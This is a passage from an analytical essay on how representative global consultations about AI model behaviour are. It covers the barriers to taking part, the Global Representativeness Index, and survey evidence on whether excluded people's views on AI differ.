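OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* also lists where people may use ChatGPT, including Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh, and warns that the company may block or suspend the accounts of people who use it elsewhere. Some people in unlisted places disguise their location to use ChatGPT. They would take a risk by accepting an invitation to tell the company about their lives.

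Many people in supported countries use AI but not these products. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their study misses anyone who encounters AI mainly through an assistant in WhatsApp or a search engine. Their number could be large in countries where people go online mainly through WhatsApp. OpenAI or Anthropic would miss this group even if it interviewed all of its users there.

### Reading the questions

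OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English. By the usual estimates, about 1.5 billion people speak English at any level, so this requirement alone excluded more than four-fifths of the world's population.

Letting participants write in their own language probably made the answers richer. A Kenyan could give her reasons in Swahili, in which she might express herself more precisely. But she first had to read four English replies to an English prompt, so everyone who answered in Swahili could also read English. In Kenya, as in India, people who read English have usually had more schooling and are more likely to live in a city. The survey therefore could not reach beyond the English-speaking elite, even though it included answers in Swahili.

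The rule also limited what participants could judge. A Japanese participant who ranks English replies cannot show whether ChatGPT is polite enough in Japanese, where verb forms express respect. Defaults about tone and bluntness matter most in the language a person uses with the model.

Translating everything would remove the English requirement, and Meta has shown that translation is feasible for a few widely spoken languages. However, a translated interface helps only people who can read it. UNESCO estimates that around 740 million adults, nearly two-thirds of them women, cannot read and write. Many more can read a text message but would struggle to compare four long chatbot replies that differ mainly in emphasis. Some people speak one language at home but learned to read in another, so they may find a translation into their mother tongue harder to read than text in the official language.

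Letting people speak instead of type can also fail, as the Rappler team found when it had trouble transcribing its focus groups. Meeting face to face avoided the problems of internet access and typing, but speech recognition software such as OpenAI's own Whisper handled some of the languages badly. OpenAI describes these as major languages of the Philippines, and one of them, Tagalog, is the basis of the national language.

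The team had solved the problem at recruitment, but it returned at transcription. If software garbles what a Hiligaynon speaker said, the analysis may misrepresent her argument or include less of it than of her English-speaking neighbour's. The list of participants would still show both women as present. Organisers can pay human transcribers, but this takes time, and the cost rises with each language added. Speech recognition has improved since 2023, but it is probably still worst for languages with few recordings to train it on. Those languages are often spoken where literacy is lowest and people most need to take part by speaking.

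Translation also leaves the content of the questions unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. Suppose researchers choose prompts that are controversial in the United States and translate them into Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. A Malawian might have no strong opinion on any of them. She could complete the survey and count as a participant from Malawi without being asked about disputes she cares about, such as how a chatbot should respond to an accusation of witchcraft.

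*Surveys Considered Harmful?* suggests that this problem is common. Its review of 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI found Western assumptions in how the surveys framed ethical concepts and social values. Only six of the papers had an author from the Global South, and eleven had no author from the country they studied. Thirty-eight showed no sign that participants had commented on the survey during its design. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used "representative" inconsistently.

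The same review gives an example of a survey misrepresenting a minority in Britain, a "covered" country with excellent statistics. Two sets of British health surveys, both described as nationally representative, put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%, so at least one of them was wrong. The researchers did not see a discrepancy like this among people who identified as European.

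### Finding the time, and being old enough

The exercises usually take between fifteen minutes and an hour or more. Payment helps, but it also affects who comes, because an hour's fee is worth most to people with spare hours and little other income. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid in line with local minimum wages and found that many of their participants were college students. A smaller share of participants had salaried office jobs than in the general adult population.

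A mother who farms and looks after small children may never have an uninterrupted hour, let alone one during a scheduled online discussion. Women do more unpaid housework and care than men in nearly every country, so long sessions probably widen the gap between women and men that begins with internet access. Short tasks that people can stop and resume would help, though they leave less room for the careful thought that organisers say they want.

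Age limits are the last barrier and the easiest for organisers to defend. Prolific accepts only adults, and researchers need a parent's consent to question children, which would be hard to get online. But an age limit excludes a much larger share of people in some countries than in others. About half of Malawi's people are under 18, compared with fewer than one in five in the European Union. The limit also excludes some of the people most likely to be online. According to ITU, 86% of 15- to 24-year-olds worldwide use the internet, against 74% of everyone else, and the gap is widest in low-income countries.

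No such rule excludes old people, but few of them reach the step where it would apply. ITU (2025) reports that the least connected adults are those aged 75 and over. A consultation that sets a quota for "55 and over" can fill it with people in their late fifties.

### Censuses, governments and hosts

Organisers can avoid most of these barriers by sending interviewers to people's homes or working through local groups, but both methods depend on institutions that many places also lack.

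Organisers use census figures on the size of each group to set quotas, and they draw random samples from the small areas into which a census divides the country. The Democratic Republic of Congo held its last full census in 1984 and Nigeria in 2006, and India is only now replacing its census of 2011. Quotas based on an old count reserve too many places for villages that people have since left and too few for the new settlements around Kinshasa or Lagos. Even a recent census can miss many people. South Africa's statistics office estimated that its 2022 count missed about 31% of the population, and adjusted the totals to compensate.

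Researchers next need a list of homes. In Denmark they can draw names from a population register, but many informal settlements have neither street names nor house numbers. Survey teams can work around this by mapping an area on foot and visiting, say, every tenth dwelling. This method works well if interviewers are trained and supervised, but it costs far more than an online panel. Without it, the sample over-represents people in formal housing, who tend to be richer, and misses migrants and people who rent a room in somebody else's house.

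Governments can close this route altogether. In China, foreign organisations need official approval and a licensed local agency to run a social survey. The CIVICUS Monitor, which rates civic freedoms around the world, has for several years placed most of humanity in "repressed" or "closed" countries, its two worst categories. Even if a survey goes ahead, people in such countries may have good reason to be careful. A Russian who knows that neighbours have been prosecuted for criticising the army may not tell a stranger how a chatbot should discuss the war. Her cautious answer looks the same as a sincere one in the dataset, so this barrier can distort the results without reducing the number of participants. It also affects questions about political content, one of the topics on which OpenAI found most disagreement.

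Restrictions on civic groups also matter because organisers rely heavily on these groups to recruit participants. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 projects recruited people to help design AI systems. Most recruited through existing organisations or through social media, websites, advertisements and formal events. The project researchers usually made first contact, and some got access only because they had worked with the community before. Most projects were in the Global North.

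A project that recruits through a farmers' association reaches its members, who may own more land than the labourers they hire. If only a church can host a meeting, its views on religion and family will probably be over-represented. An organiser can balance one group against another in a district with twenty active groups, but if there is only one, she has to rely on it or go elsewhere. Most will go elsewhere, which is one reason the same well-organised communities are consulted repeatedly.

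Kim and colleagues also cite interviews by Kallina and Singh in which 70% of AI practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough. The practitioners found some groups hard to identify or contact, and those groups had little incentive to respond. Kim and colleagues had a mild version of the same problem. They approached ten researchers they already knew of, interviewed five, and acknowledge that their personal networks influenced the selection.

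### Two adults compared

A simple calculation shows how the barriers combine. Treat each one as a gate. The share of a group that can take part is

share able to take part = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Here p₁ is the share that passes the first gate, p₂ is the share *of those people* that passes the second, and so on.

The table compares rural adults in Malawi with urban adults in South Africa for a hypothetical hour-long survey in English. The survey recruits through an online panel with the same list of countries as People for Research's main sign-up form. The first figure for Malawi is ITU's 2025 average for rural people in low-income countries, which includes rural Malawians. Figures marked "assumed" are illustrations, not measurements.

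| Gate | Rural adult in Malawi | Urban adult in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 14% | 80% (assumed) |
| Lives where the panel accepts sign-ups | 0% | 100% |
| Can receive the payment | 50% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| Reads English well enough | 30% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Has a free hour and enough data | 40% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
| **Able to take part** | **0%** | **30%** |

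For South Africa, 0.80 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.30. For Malawi, one of the factors is zero, so the product is zero, and it would stay zero even if the organisers translated the survey into Chichewa, shortened it to ten minutes and doubled the fee. They could also easily miss the problem, since people who never reach the survey can't refuse it or leave it half-finished.

If the panel began to accept Malawians, the product would become 0.14 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0084, or about eight adults in a thousand. Urban South Africans would still be 36 times as likely to be able to take part. A translation that every internet user could read would raise the Malawian figure to only 2.8%. The 14% figure for internet use may be too low, given ITU's later revisions, but with 20% online and no translation, the result would still be only 1.2%.

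Each figure covers only people who passed the earlier steps. This matters because rural Malawians who are online are more likely than their neighbours to read English, since internet access and English literacy both depend on schooling and income. An organiser who multiplied separate figures for the whole rural population would underestimate how many people could take part and overlook how unusual they are. Those eight in a thousand would probably include many teachers, students and charity workers, but few of the subsistence farmers who make up most of the rural population.

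An invitation inside Claude would avoid the panel's restrictions on who can join. South Africa is on Anthropic's current list of supported countries, and Malawi was on a list that the technology site Geeky Gadgets published when Claude 2 was the latest model. But people would need a Claude account to see the invitation. If we assume that 1% of rural Malawian adults who are online have one, about one in 700 rural Malawian adults would see it.

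The comparison also makes South Africa look better than it is, because it leaves out the rural population. Even among urban adults, seventy per cent would be unable to take part. OpenAI's survey included residents of South Africa. Malawi appears only in a footnote, in what seems to be a list of participants' countries of origin, so any Malawian who took part was probably living elsewhere.

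## How can the gap between a sample and the world be measured?

One respondent is enough to add a country to a consultation's total, so the number of countries is a poor measure of how well a sample matches the world. Of PRISM's 75 countries of birth, 23 contributed one person each, according to Kirk and colleagues' full list. They included Brazil, with more than 200 million people, and Tonga, with about 100,000. India and China together have over a third of the world's people, so a sample of 1,500 that mirrored the world would have included more than 500 people from those two countries. PRISM had nine participants born in India and four born in China, and none of its participants lived in either country.

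A sample can also lose most of its participants and still include most of its countries. Of the 1,500 people in PRISM, 530 returned for the follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026). They were born in 52 countries, compared with 75 for the original sample.

Some organisers instead add up the populations of the countries they survey. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* as covering 21 countries and "representing 63% of the world's population". The survey was careful, with about 1,000 interviews in a typical country, most of them by telephone. But the 63% is the 21 countries' combined share of the world's population, so it would be the same if UNDP had interviewed one person in each.

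### The Global Representativeness Index

Hadfield and Konya designed the Global Representativeness Index (GRI) to replace such counts with a score from 0 to 1. It compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population:

GRI = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the sample, q₁ is its share of the population, and the bars mean that the sign of the difference is ignored. Take a world of three countries:

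| Country | Share of population | Share of sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| C | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40 points, so the GRI is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The formula halves the total because it counts every misplaced participant twice, once in the surplus from B or C and once in the shortfall from A. If the sample had 1,000 people, the organisers would have to replace 400 of them with people from A to match the population.

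The score depends heavily on how finely the organisers divide people, so good scores on single traits can hide large gaps. Imagine two countries of equal size, each half women, and a sample made up of equal numbers of women from the first and men from the second. The sample scores a perfect 1.0 on gender and on country separately. It scores 0.5 when the organisers divide people by country and gender together, because it has no men from the first country and no women from the second.

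Hadfield and Konya's most demanding breakdown, country by gender by age, has 2,699 groups. No sample of 1,000 people can match all of them. Malawi, for example, has about 0.26% of the world's population, so a proportional sample would include two or three Malawians, too few to cover twelve combinations of gender and age bracket. Kirk and colleagues had the same difficulty matching their British and American samples to the census, and wrote that it is "impossible to sample 0.83 Black women" between 18 and 24.

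To find out how high a score could go, Hadfield and Konya simulated 1,000 samples of each size, all allocated as well as possible. On country by gender by age, the best attainable score averaged:

| People in the sample | Highest attainable GRI |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 |

They suggest dividing a survey's raw score by this maximum, which is fairer to small surveys. They also propose calling any raw score below 0.4 "poor", but even an ideal sample of 100 would score only slightly above that.

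The GRI does not distinguish between hearing too little from a group and hearing nothing. Go back to the three countries. If a sample is split 50/40/10, its score is 0.9. If it is split 70/30/0, its score is also 0.9, though a tenth of the world is now absent. Hadfield and Konya therefore add a diversity score:

diversity score = (sizeable groups with at least one participant) ÷ (all sizeable groups)

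The first sample scores 1 and the second scores two-thirds. A group is sizeable if a proportional sample would contain at least about one of its members, which for 1,000 people means 0.1% of the population. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* page halves this threshold, so the two versions can give different results for the same survey. It gives 0.925 as the highest attainable diversity score for 1,000 people when groups are combinations of country, gender and age. One participant is enough to represent a group, so the diversity score shares some of the weakness of counting countries. But it measures the share of sizeable groups that are represented, so an organiser cannot raise it by adding one person from a country as small as Tonga.

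### How Global Dialogues scores

In February 2026, Hadfield and Konya published scores for seven rounds of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's regular consultation of about 1,000 people. The table shows the average scores alongside those of two much larger surveys. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981, and Afrobarometer surveys public opinion in Africa.

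| Breakdown | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Afrobarometer (against its own 39 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Religion | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Country by religion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Country by urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
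| Country by gender by age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The figures for age and for urban or rural residence come from the Collective Intelligence Project's website, which averages a slightly different set of rounds.

A score of 0.34 means that about 660 of every 1,000 places went to people in the wrong group. An ideal sample of that size would still misplace about 210, so about 450 of these errors were avoidable in principle. Global Dialogues achieved 43% of the ideal sample's score on this breakdown and 44% on country by urban or rural residence, where an ideal sample would score 0.95. These comparisons assume that organisers can recruit anyone they choose, which is impossible in practice.

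The scores have not improved over successive rounds. The first seven rounds all scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on country, gender and age combined, with the highest score in the fourth. The eighth, with 904 participants, scored 0.30. Its slightly smaller sample lowers the maximum possible score, but not by enough to account for the drop.

The continents match much better than the countries because of how participants were recruited. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how Prolific set quotas for regions of the world in proportion to their populations. In regions where participants were hard to find, Prolific let people from any country in the region take the places, first come, first served. A region's quota can then be filled from whichever country has the most panel members. In 2023, for instance, all 6,584 African members of Prolific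 who met PRISM's criteria lived in South Africa. Prolific has since opened to more countries for Global Dialogues, but a regional quota still doesn't spread places among the countries in the region.

With only two groups, urban and rural, the GRI is 1 minus the error in either group's share, so the score of 0.63 means that the rural share was off by 37 percentage points. About 45% of the world's people lived in rural areas in 2018, the year of the United Nations benchmark, so the score implies that only about 8% of the participants did.

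A gap between the sample and the world can change the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 53% of urban participants in the sixth round used AI daily, compared with 38% of rural ones. If the sample's rural share is 37 points too low, this 15-point difference makes the overall figure too high by 0.37 × 15, or between five and six points. The true error is probably larger, because the rural participants had all joined an online panel, while most rural people in poor countries are offline.

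### Why a bigger and more careful survey can score lower

The World Values Survey uses probability samples and averages almost 58,000 people per wave, yet it scores only 0.20 on the finest breakdown. Even its waves of 60,000 people or more score between 0.17 and 0.22.

One reason is that it covers about 40 countries per wave, against almost 60 for Global Dialogues. A survey that leaves out countries with half of the world's people cannot score above 0.5 on country. The other reason is that it interviews a similar number of people in each country regardless of population. India has about 18% of the world's people but would get only 2.5% of the interviews if they were divided equally among 40 countries, which alone would lower the score by about 0.15. The Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of 35 countries shows the same effect. It interviewed about 1,000 people each in India and Singapore, and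 scored a perfect 1.0 for diversity by country but only 0.56 on the GRI, even though the index compared it only with the population of those 35 countries.

Equal samples are sensible for comparing countries, since an estimate for Singapore needs nearly as many interviews as an estimate for India. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* (GRI) page treats the World Values Survey as a sample of the whole world, but researchers using the data do not have to. *Conditional Values* (2026), which analyses attitudes to AI in 24 samples from the latest wave, gives each country the same weight and states that the result is "not a global population parameter". The GRI also describes the sample before weighting. Once analysts weight the answers, the World Values Survey gives far more precise estimates than a round of Global Dialogues.

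Afrobarometer's 0.53 compares its 53,444 respondents with the population of the 39 African countries it covers, not with the whole world, so it scores 1.00 on continent by definition. Against the world population, it would score about 0.17 on continent, which is Africa's share of humanity, and its average across all thirteen breakdowns would fall from 0.81 to about 0.35. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that scoring each survey against the population it claims to cover makes the scores comparable, but this comparability is limited because an organiser can raise the score by claiming to cover less. It is still reasonable to reward narrower claims. A consultation that called itself a survey of online panel members in 60 countries would deserve a better score than one that claims to cover the world.

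### The scores and the publicity

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". Banks, writing for Prolific, calls the sample "genuinely globally representative". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a sample in which two-thirds of the places are in the wrong group and fewer than one participant in ten is rural.

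The organisation's other claim, that Global Dialogues is the "most representative" source of its kind, has more support. It is more representative than the World Values Survey on every breakdown that involves country, but less so on age and on urban or rural residence, the traits on which online recruitment does worst. The published comparisons also leave out the Gallup World Poll. According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), this poll uses random samples in more than 150 countries and areas, home to over 98% of the world's adults. Gallup typically interviews 1,000 people in each, so the poll would probably do badly on country, but it should reach far more rural people than an online panel can.

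The findings also include claims about the whole world. Agnew writes that "more than 1 in 10 people across the planet" use AI for emotional support every day. About 15% of participants reported doing so, and about a quarter of humanity was offline. The claim would be just about right if all internet users, including children, used chatbots this way as often as the panel members who took part, but they probably don't.

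Hadfield and Konya's *About* page (2025) lists Konya's affiliation as Remesh, so both he and Hadfield work for organisations behind Global Dialogues and have an interest in its looking good. They nevertheless published scores that undercut its publicity, along with the code and data needed to check them, which makes the low scores more credible. The favourable comparison with the World Values Survey calls for more caution because it depends on treating that survey as a sample of the world.

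### What the index leaves out

Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that their formula makes a value judgement by counting every person equally. This suits a consultation that claims to represent all humans or all adults. A developer consulting its users would need a different benchmark, which the software allows. They also offer a variant, the Strategic Representativeness Index, whose targets are proportional to the square root of each group's population. India has nearly 70 times as many people as Malawi, but under this variant it would get only about eight times as many places. Small countries would have enough participants to be worth analysing, but the sample would represent humanity as a whole less accurately.

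Some of the benchmarks are old. The religious data date from 2010, and several countries have become much more secular since then. A sample that correctly included more people without a religion in those countries could therefore score lower.

The index's most serious limit is that it treats everyone in a group as interchangeable. A 30-year-old woman in Malawi counts the same whether she is a teacher in Lilongwe with a laptop or a farmer who has never been online. None of the thirteen breakdowns includes education, income, internet access or willingness to spend half an hour discussing AI with strangers. About 12% of the 40,960 people in the data behind *Conditional Values* had not heard of AI. An organiser could replace every such person with an AI enthusiast of the same age, sex and country without changing the score on country by gender by age.

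## Do the missing people want something different from AI?

An online consultation that misses most of the world can still produce the right averages if the missing people would have given similar answers. This is hard to check because the surveys that reach people without internet access mostly ask whether AI is good or bad, and the consultations that ask how a chatbot should behave rarely reach them. General attitudes to AI therefore have to serve as a proxy for the more detailed preferences.

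### People with and without the internet

The cleanest comparison comes from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for a British safety charity. Gallup asked people with and without internet access the same question in the same year. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), face-to-face interviewers visit every third household from a starting point, and a computer picks which resident aged 15 or over to interview. They skip places that are dangerous or reachable only on foot, by animal or by small boat, so the poll also misses some people.

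In 2021, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Would these mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years? Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) gives the answers:

| | Mostly help | Mostly harm | No opinion or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with internet access | 44% | 26% | 27% |
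| People without internet access | 28% | 32% | 38% |
| Everyone | 39% | 28% | 30% |

A survey of internet users alone would have overstated optimism about AI by five points, and it would also have overstated how many people had a view. Offline people were 16 points less likely to expect AI to help but only 6 points more likely to expect harm. Most of the 16-point gap arose because more offline people didn't know or had no opinion.

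Offline people live mostly in poorer countries, where people were more pessimistic about AI in general, which may explain some of this gap. But the gap remained when Lloyd's Register Foundation compared people with similar schooling. Among people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports a similar pattern in more recent surveys of 25 countries. Interviewers conducted the surveys face to face in places such as Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil. People who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. People with less education were generally more concerned, as were women in many countries and older adults in 18 of the 25.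 In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Most of the groups that an online panel tends to miss are therefore more worried about AI than the people it reaches.

### Does the order of the regions reverse?

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users suggest that people are most optimistic about AI in the regions where the company reached the fewest people. Claude scored each interview's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67% of interviews scored above the midpoint. Anthropic calls the rest negative, but they seem to include neutral interviews, because the two shares add up to 100%. The share of interviews called negative was smallest in Sub-Saharan Africa and largest in Western Europe.

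The table compares these results with the two surveys that include offline people.

| Region | Claude users not positive, 2025 (Anthropic) | Mostly help / mostly harm, 2021 (Lloyd's Register Foundation) | More concerned than excited, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 36% | 48% / 27% (with Northern Europe) | Germany 29%, France 35%, UK 39% |
| North America | 35% | 33% / 34% | US 50%, Canada 45% |
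| East Asia | 35% | 57% / 13% | South Korea 16%, Japan 28% |
| South Asia | 31% | 31% / 36% | India 19% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 30% / 34% | Brazil 48%, Argentina 39%, Mexico 35% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 24% | East 22% / 51%, South 24% / 37%, Centre and West 30% / 37% | Kenya 31%, South Africa 30%, Nigeria 24% |

Between the first two columns, the order nearly reverses. Ranking all twelve of Anthropic's regions from most to least positive on both measures gives a correlation of about −0.7, where −1 would be a complete reversal. (The regional boundaries match only roughly.)

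Self-selection could cause such a reversal, because it is stronger where fewer people use AI. Suppose 40% of adults in one country use AI, and 70% of these users are positive about it. In a second country, only 2% use it, and 80% of them are positive. If 40% of non-users are positive in both countries, then 52% of all adults are positive in the first and 41% in the second. The second country would rank higher in a survey of users but lower in a survey of all adults. Anthropic offers a similar explanation. Its interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have contributed.

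However, the two columns also differ in wording and year, which can change the results substantially. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans told Gallup that AI would mostly harm people. In 2025, 31% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Both surveys aimed to represent all adults, so the choice of sample can explain little of this 26-point difference, which is more than twice the gap between Claude users in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

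Question wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Gallup's question mentioned robots that think for themselves and asked people to choose between help and harm. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 43% of Kenyans did. When Gallup tested new questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, many resisted an either/or choice, and one Indian participant described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that participants also found an abstract definition of AI confusing. Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, therefore names specific AI tools and asks about each emotion separately. It should allow a much better comparison than the 2021 question does.

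Opinion has also changed over time. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. The order of regions can change even when the question stays the same. Latin Americans and North Americans were the most sceptical about AI's benefits in the 2019 World Risk Poll, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's analysis. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) reports that 49% of Latin Americans expected mostly harm. The figure for 2021 was 34%, although the two analyses may have treated people without an opinion differently.

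Pew's survey took place in the same year as Anthropic's interviews, so it is the better check on them. It supports a reversal for Latin America, since Brazilians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey, while Latin American Claude users were among the most positive in Anthropic's interviews. Online polls of the general public by the research company Ipsos also found people in parts of Latin America more optimistic than Europeans, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil and Mexico are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

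The results also reverse for East Asia, in the opposite direction. South Koreans and Japanese were relaxed about AI in both of the broad surveys, but East Asian Claude users were about as negative as North American ones. Claude's absence from China does not explain this, because Japan and South Korea were even more optimistic than China in 2021. The East Asians who use Claude may be unusually critical, or Claude may score reserved answers as less positive.

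The reversal does not hold for Africa. Nigerians, Kenyans and South Africans were all much less worried than Americans in Pew's survey, as they were among Claude users. A fifth of Nigerians gave none of the three answers, and more than half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI or didn't answer when Pew asked how much they had heard. But among Nigerians who answered, the worried only slightly outnumbered the excited, compared with five to one in the United States. This newer evidence suggests that Anthropic's African results may have the direction right, even if they exaggerate the enthusiasm, whereas the 2021 poll alone would suggest that they come from an unrepresentative sample of Africans.

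### Enthusiasts and everyone else

Attitudes to AI in general matter for collective alignment only if they correlate with opinions about how models should behave. OpenAI's grant programme offers a little evidence that they do. Some of its ten teams found that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and OpenAI reported that this optimism correlated with more support for the behaviour of AI models in general. It gave no figures and did not say which teams found this. If the pattern is common, consultations that recruit online, including OpenAI's own later survey, will tend to overestimate approval of the existing rules.

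Anthropic's Public Record allows a more exact comparison of enthusiasts with everyone else, but its figures are not directly comparable with those from the Claude interviews. About 25% of North American users raised jobs and the economy as a concern in the interviews, while 64% of the American public said in the Public Record that they were worried about job loss. Anthropic asked users an open question but showed the public a list of 20 possible harms, and people tick many worries that they would not have thought to mention.

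In the Public Record, though, heavy and light users of AI answered the same questions in the same weeks. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. These heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They were less worried than the public about every harm listed and much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. They also trusted every institution more, including AI companies, which only 15% of Americans trusted to make decisions about the technology. A consultation dominated by such people would overstate how much the public trusts the company that runs it.

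Sampling errors do not always skew results in the same direction. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those who had at most finished high school, while daily AI users were less worried than people who did not use AI. Too many graduates on a panel would therefore raise the measured level of worry, and too many AI users would lower it. An organiser who corrected only one of these errors could make the result less accurate. Offline Americans are missing from both sides of the comparison.

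### Who chooses the model, and who gains

PRISM comes closer to the question developers face, because its participants rated replies from real models. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone.

The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from each of the census-matched British and American samples. They also drew groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group's choice was the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how well that model suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people who were not male, not white or under 45. They measured this by the model's average rating out of 100 and by how often people preferred it when it was among the options they saw.

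Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the United States, groups of men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. The mixed groups were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. More generally, people outside the group that chose tended to be worse off.

The average outcome for the whole sample was better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off. The average was probably better because the white-only groups reflected the majority's preferences more consistently. An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that leaving out the minority was an improvement.

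No choice of sample could have pleased everyone. The most popular model in the American data was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models, but participants still usually preferred another model. Kirk and colleagues point out that the share who would pick it over all 20 alternatives could only be lower.

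The researchers also ranked the 21 models separately for participants from different regions. Compared with the overall ranking, one Google model fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement must be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced very different winners, and the regional groups outside Britain and the United States averaged fewer than 200 people. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Claude 2 did well in conversations on topics the participants chose themselves and badly in those about controversies.

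All of these people spoke English and belonged to Prolific. The experiment therefore shows that leaving people out can change which model is chosen even among fairly similar people, but not what people outside the panel would have chosen.

### Is country the right unit?

Organisers usually count participants by country, which makes sense if people in the same country want roughly the same things. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how far this holds in Europe. They took the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries to questions about trust, politics, climate change, gay rights and personal values. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and scored how close each person was to each model:

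closeness = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score is the average across all the questions.

People in Sweden were closest to the models and people in Bulgaria were furthest away, with an average gap of 0.090 between the two countries. The gaps between social groups were all smaller. The widest, at 0.051, was between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was 0.039. People who were more educated or less religious were closer to the models.

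Differences in social make-up explain little of the variation in scores between countries. When the researchers weighted respondents to give every country a similar social make-up, the spread between countries shrank by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in individual scores, about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and these characteristics combined explained far more than either did alone, up to 43% for one model. An organiser therefore can't rely on students in Sofia to represent Bulgaria, or on poor Swedes to represent poor Bulgarians.

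The answer also depended on the questions. For 21 questions about basic personal values, such as the importance of helping others or following rules, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to broader political questions may reflect a country's current politics and media. Model rules range from general principles such as honesty to defaults on disputed topics, so a sample from a few countries may work reasonably well for the principles but badly for the defaults.

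The study has two serious limits as evidence about missing people. It measures how far people are from the models, and two people who are equally far from a model can disagree completely with each other. It also covers only Europe and Israel, where offline people have little in common with subsistence farmers in Malawi. Still, its results give a reason not to assume that missing people are always the furthest from the models. Europeans who lived on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than city dwellers were, and people who spent little or no time online were closer than average.

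Religious and non-religious people within the same country also differ in their attitudes to AI. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 25% of Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives thought AI would mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. The gap was almost as wide among people worldwide who had both internet access and education beyond secondary school, where 47% of those who said religion was important thought AI would mostly help, compared with 64% of the rest. An organiser could fill every quota for country, age and education and still get a skewed result by recruiting too few religious people.

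National averages can also hide the views of people with particular reasons for concern. Norway, Denmark and Sweden were among the most optimistic countries in the poll. In all three, people who had experienced discrimination because of their skin colour, nationality or sex were at least ten percentage points more likely than others to expect AI to do mostly harm.

### Questions on which absence costs little

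Groups that differ in most other ways give similar answers to some questions. Heavy AI users and the American public wanted government involved in AI to almost the same extent, and Anthropic found their preferences nearly indistinguishable in eight areas, including privacy and child safety. A majority in every state wanted government involved, from 63% in Hawaii to 81% in the District of Columbia, as did 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. An unbalanced sample of Americans would have given the same broad result on this question.

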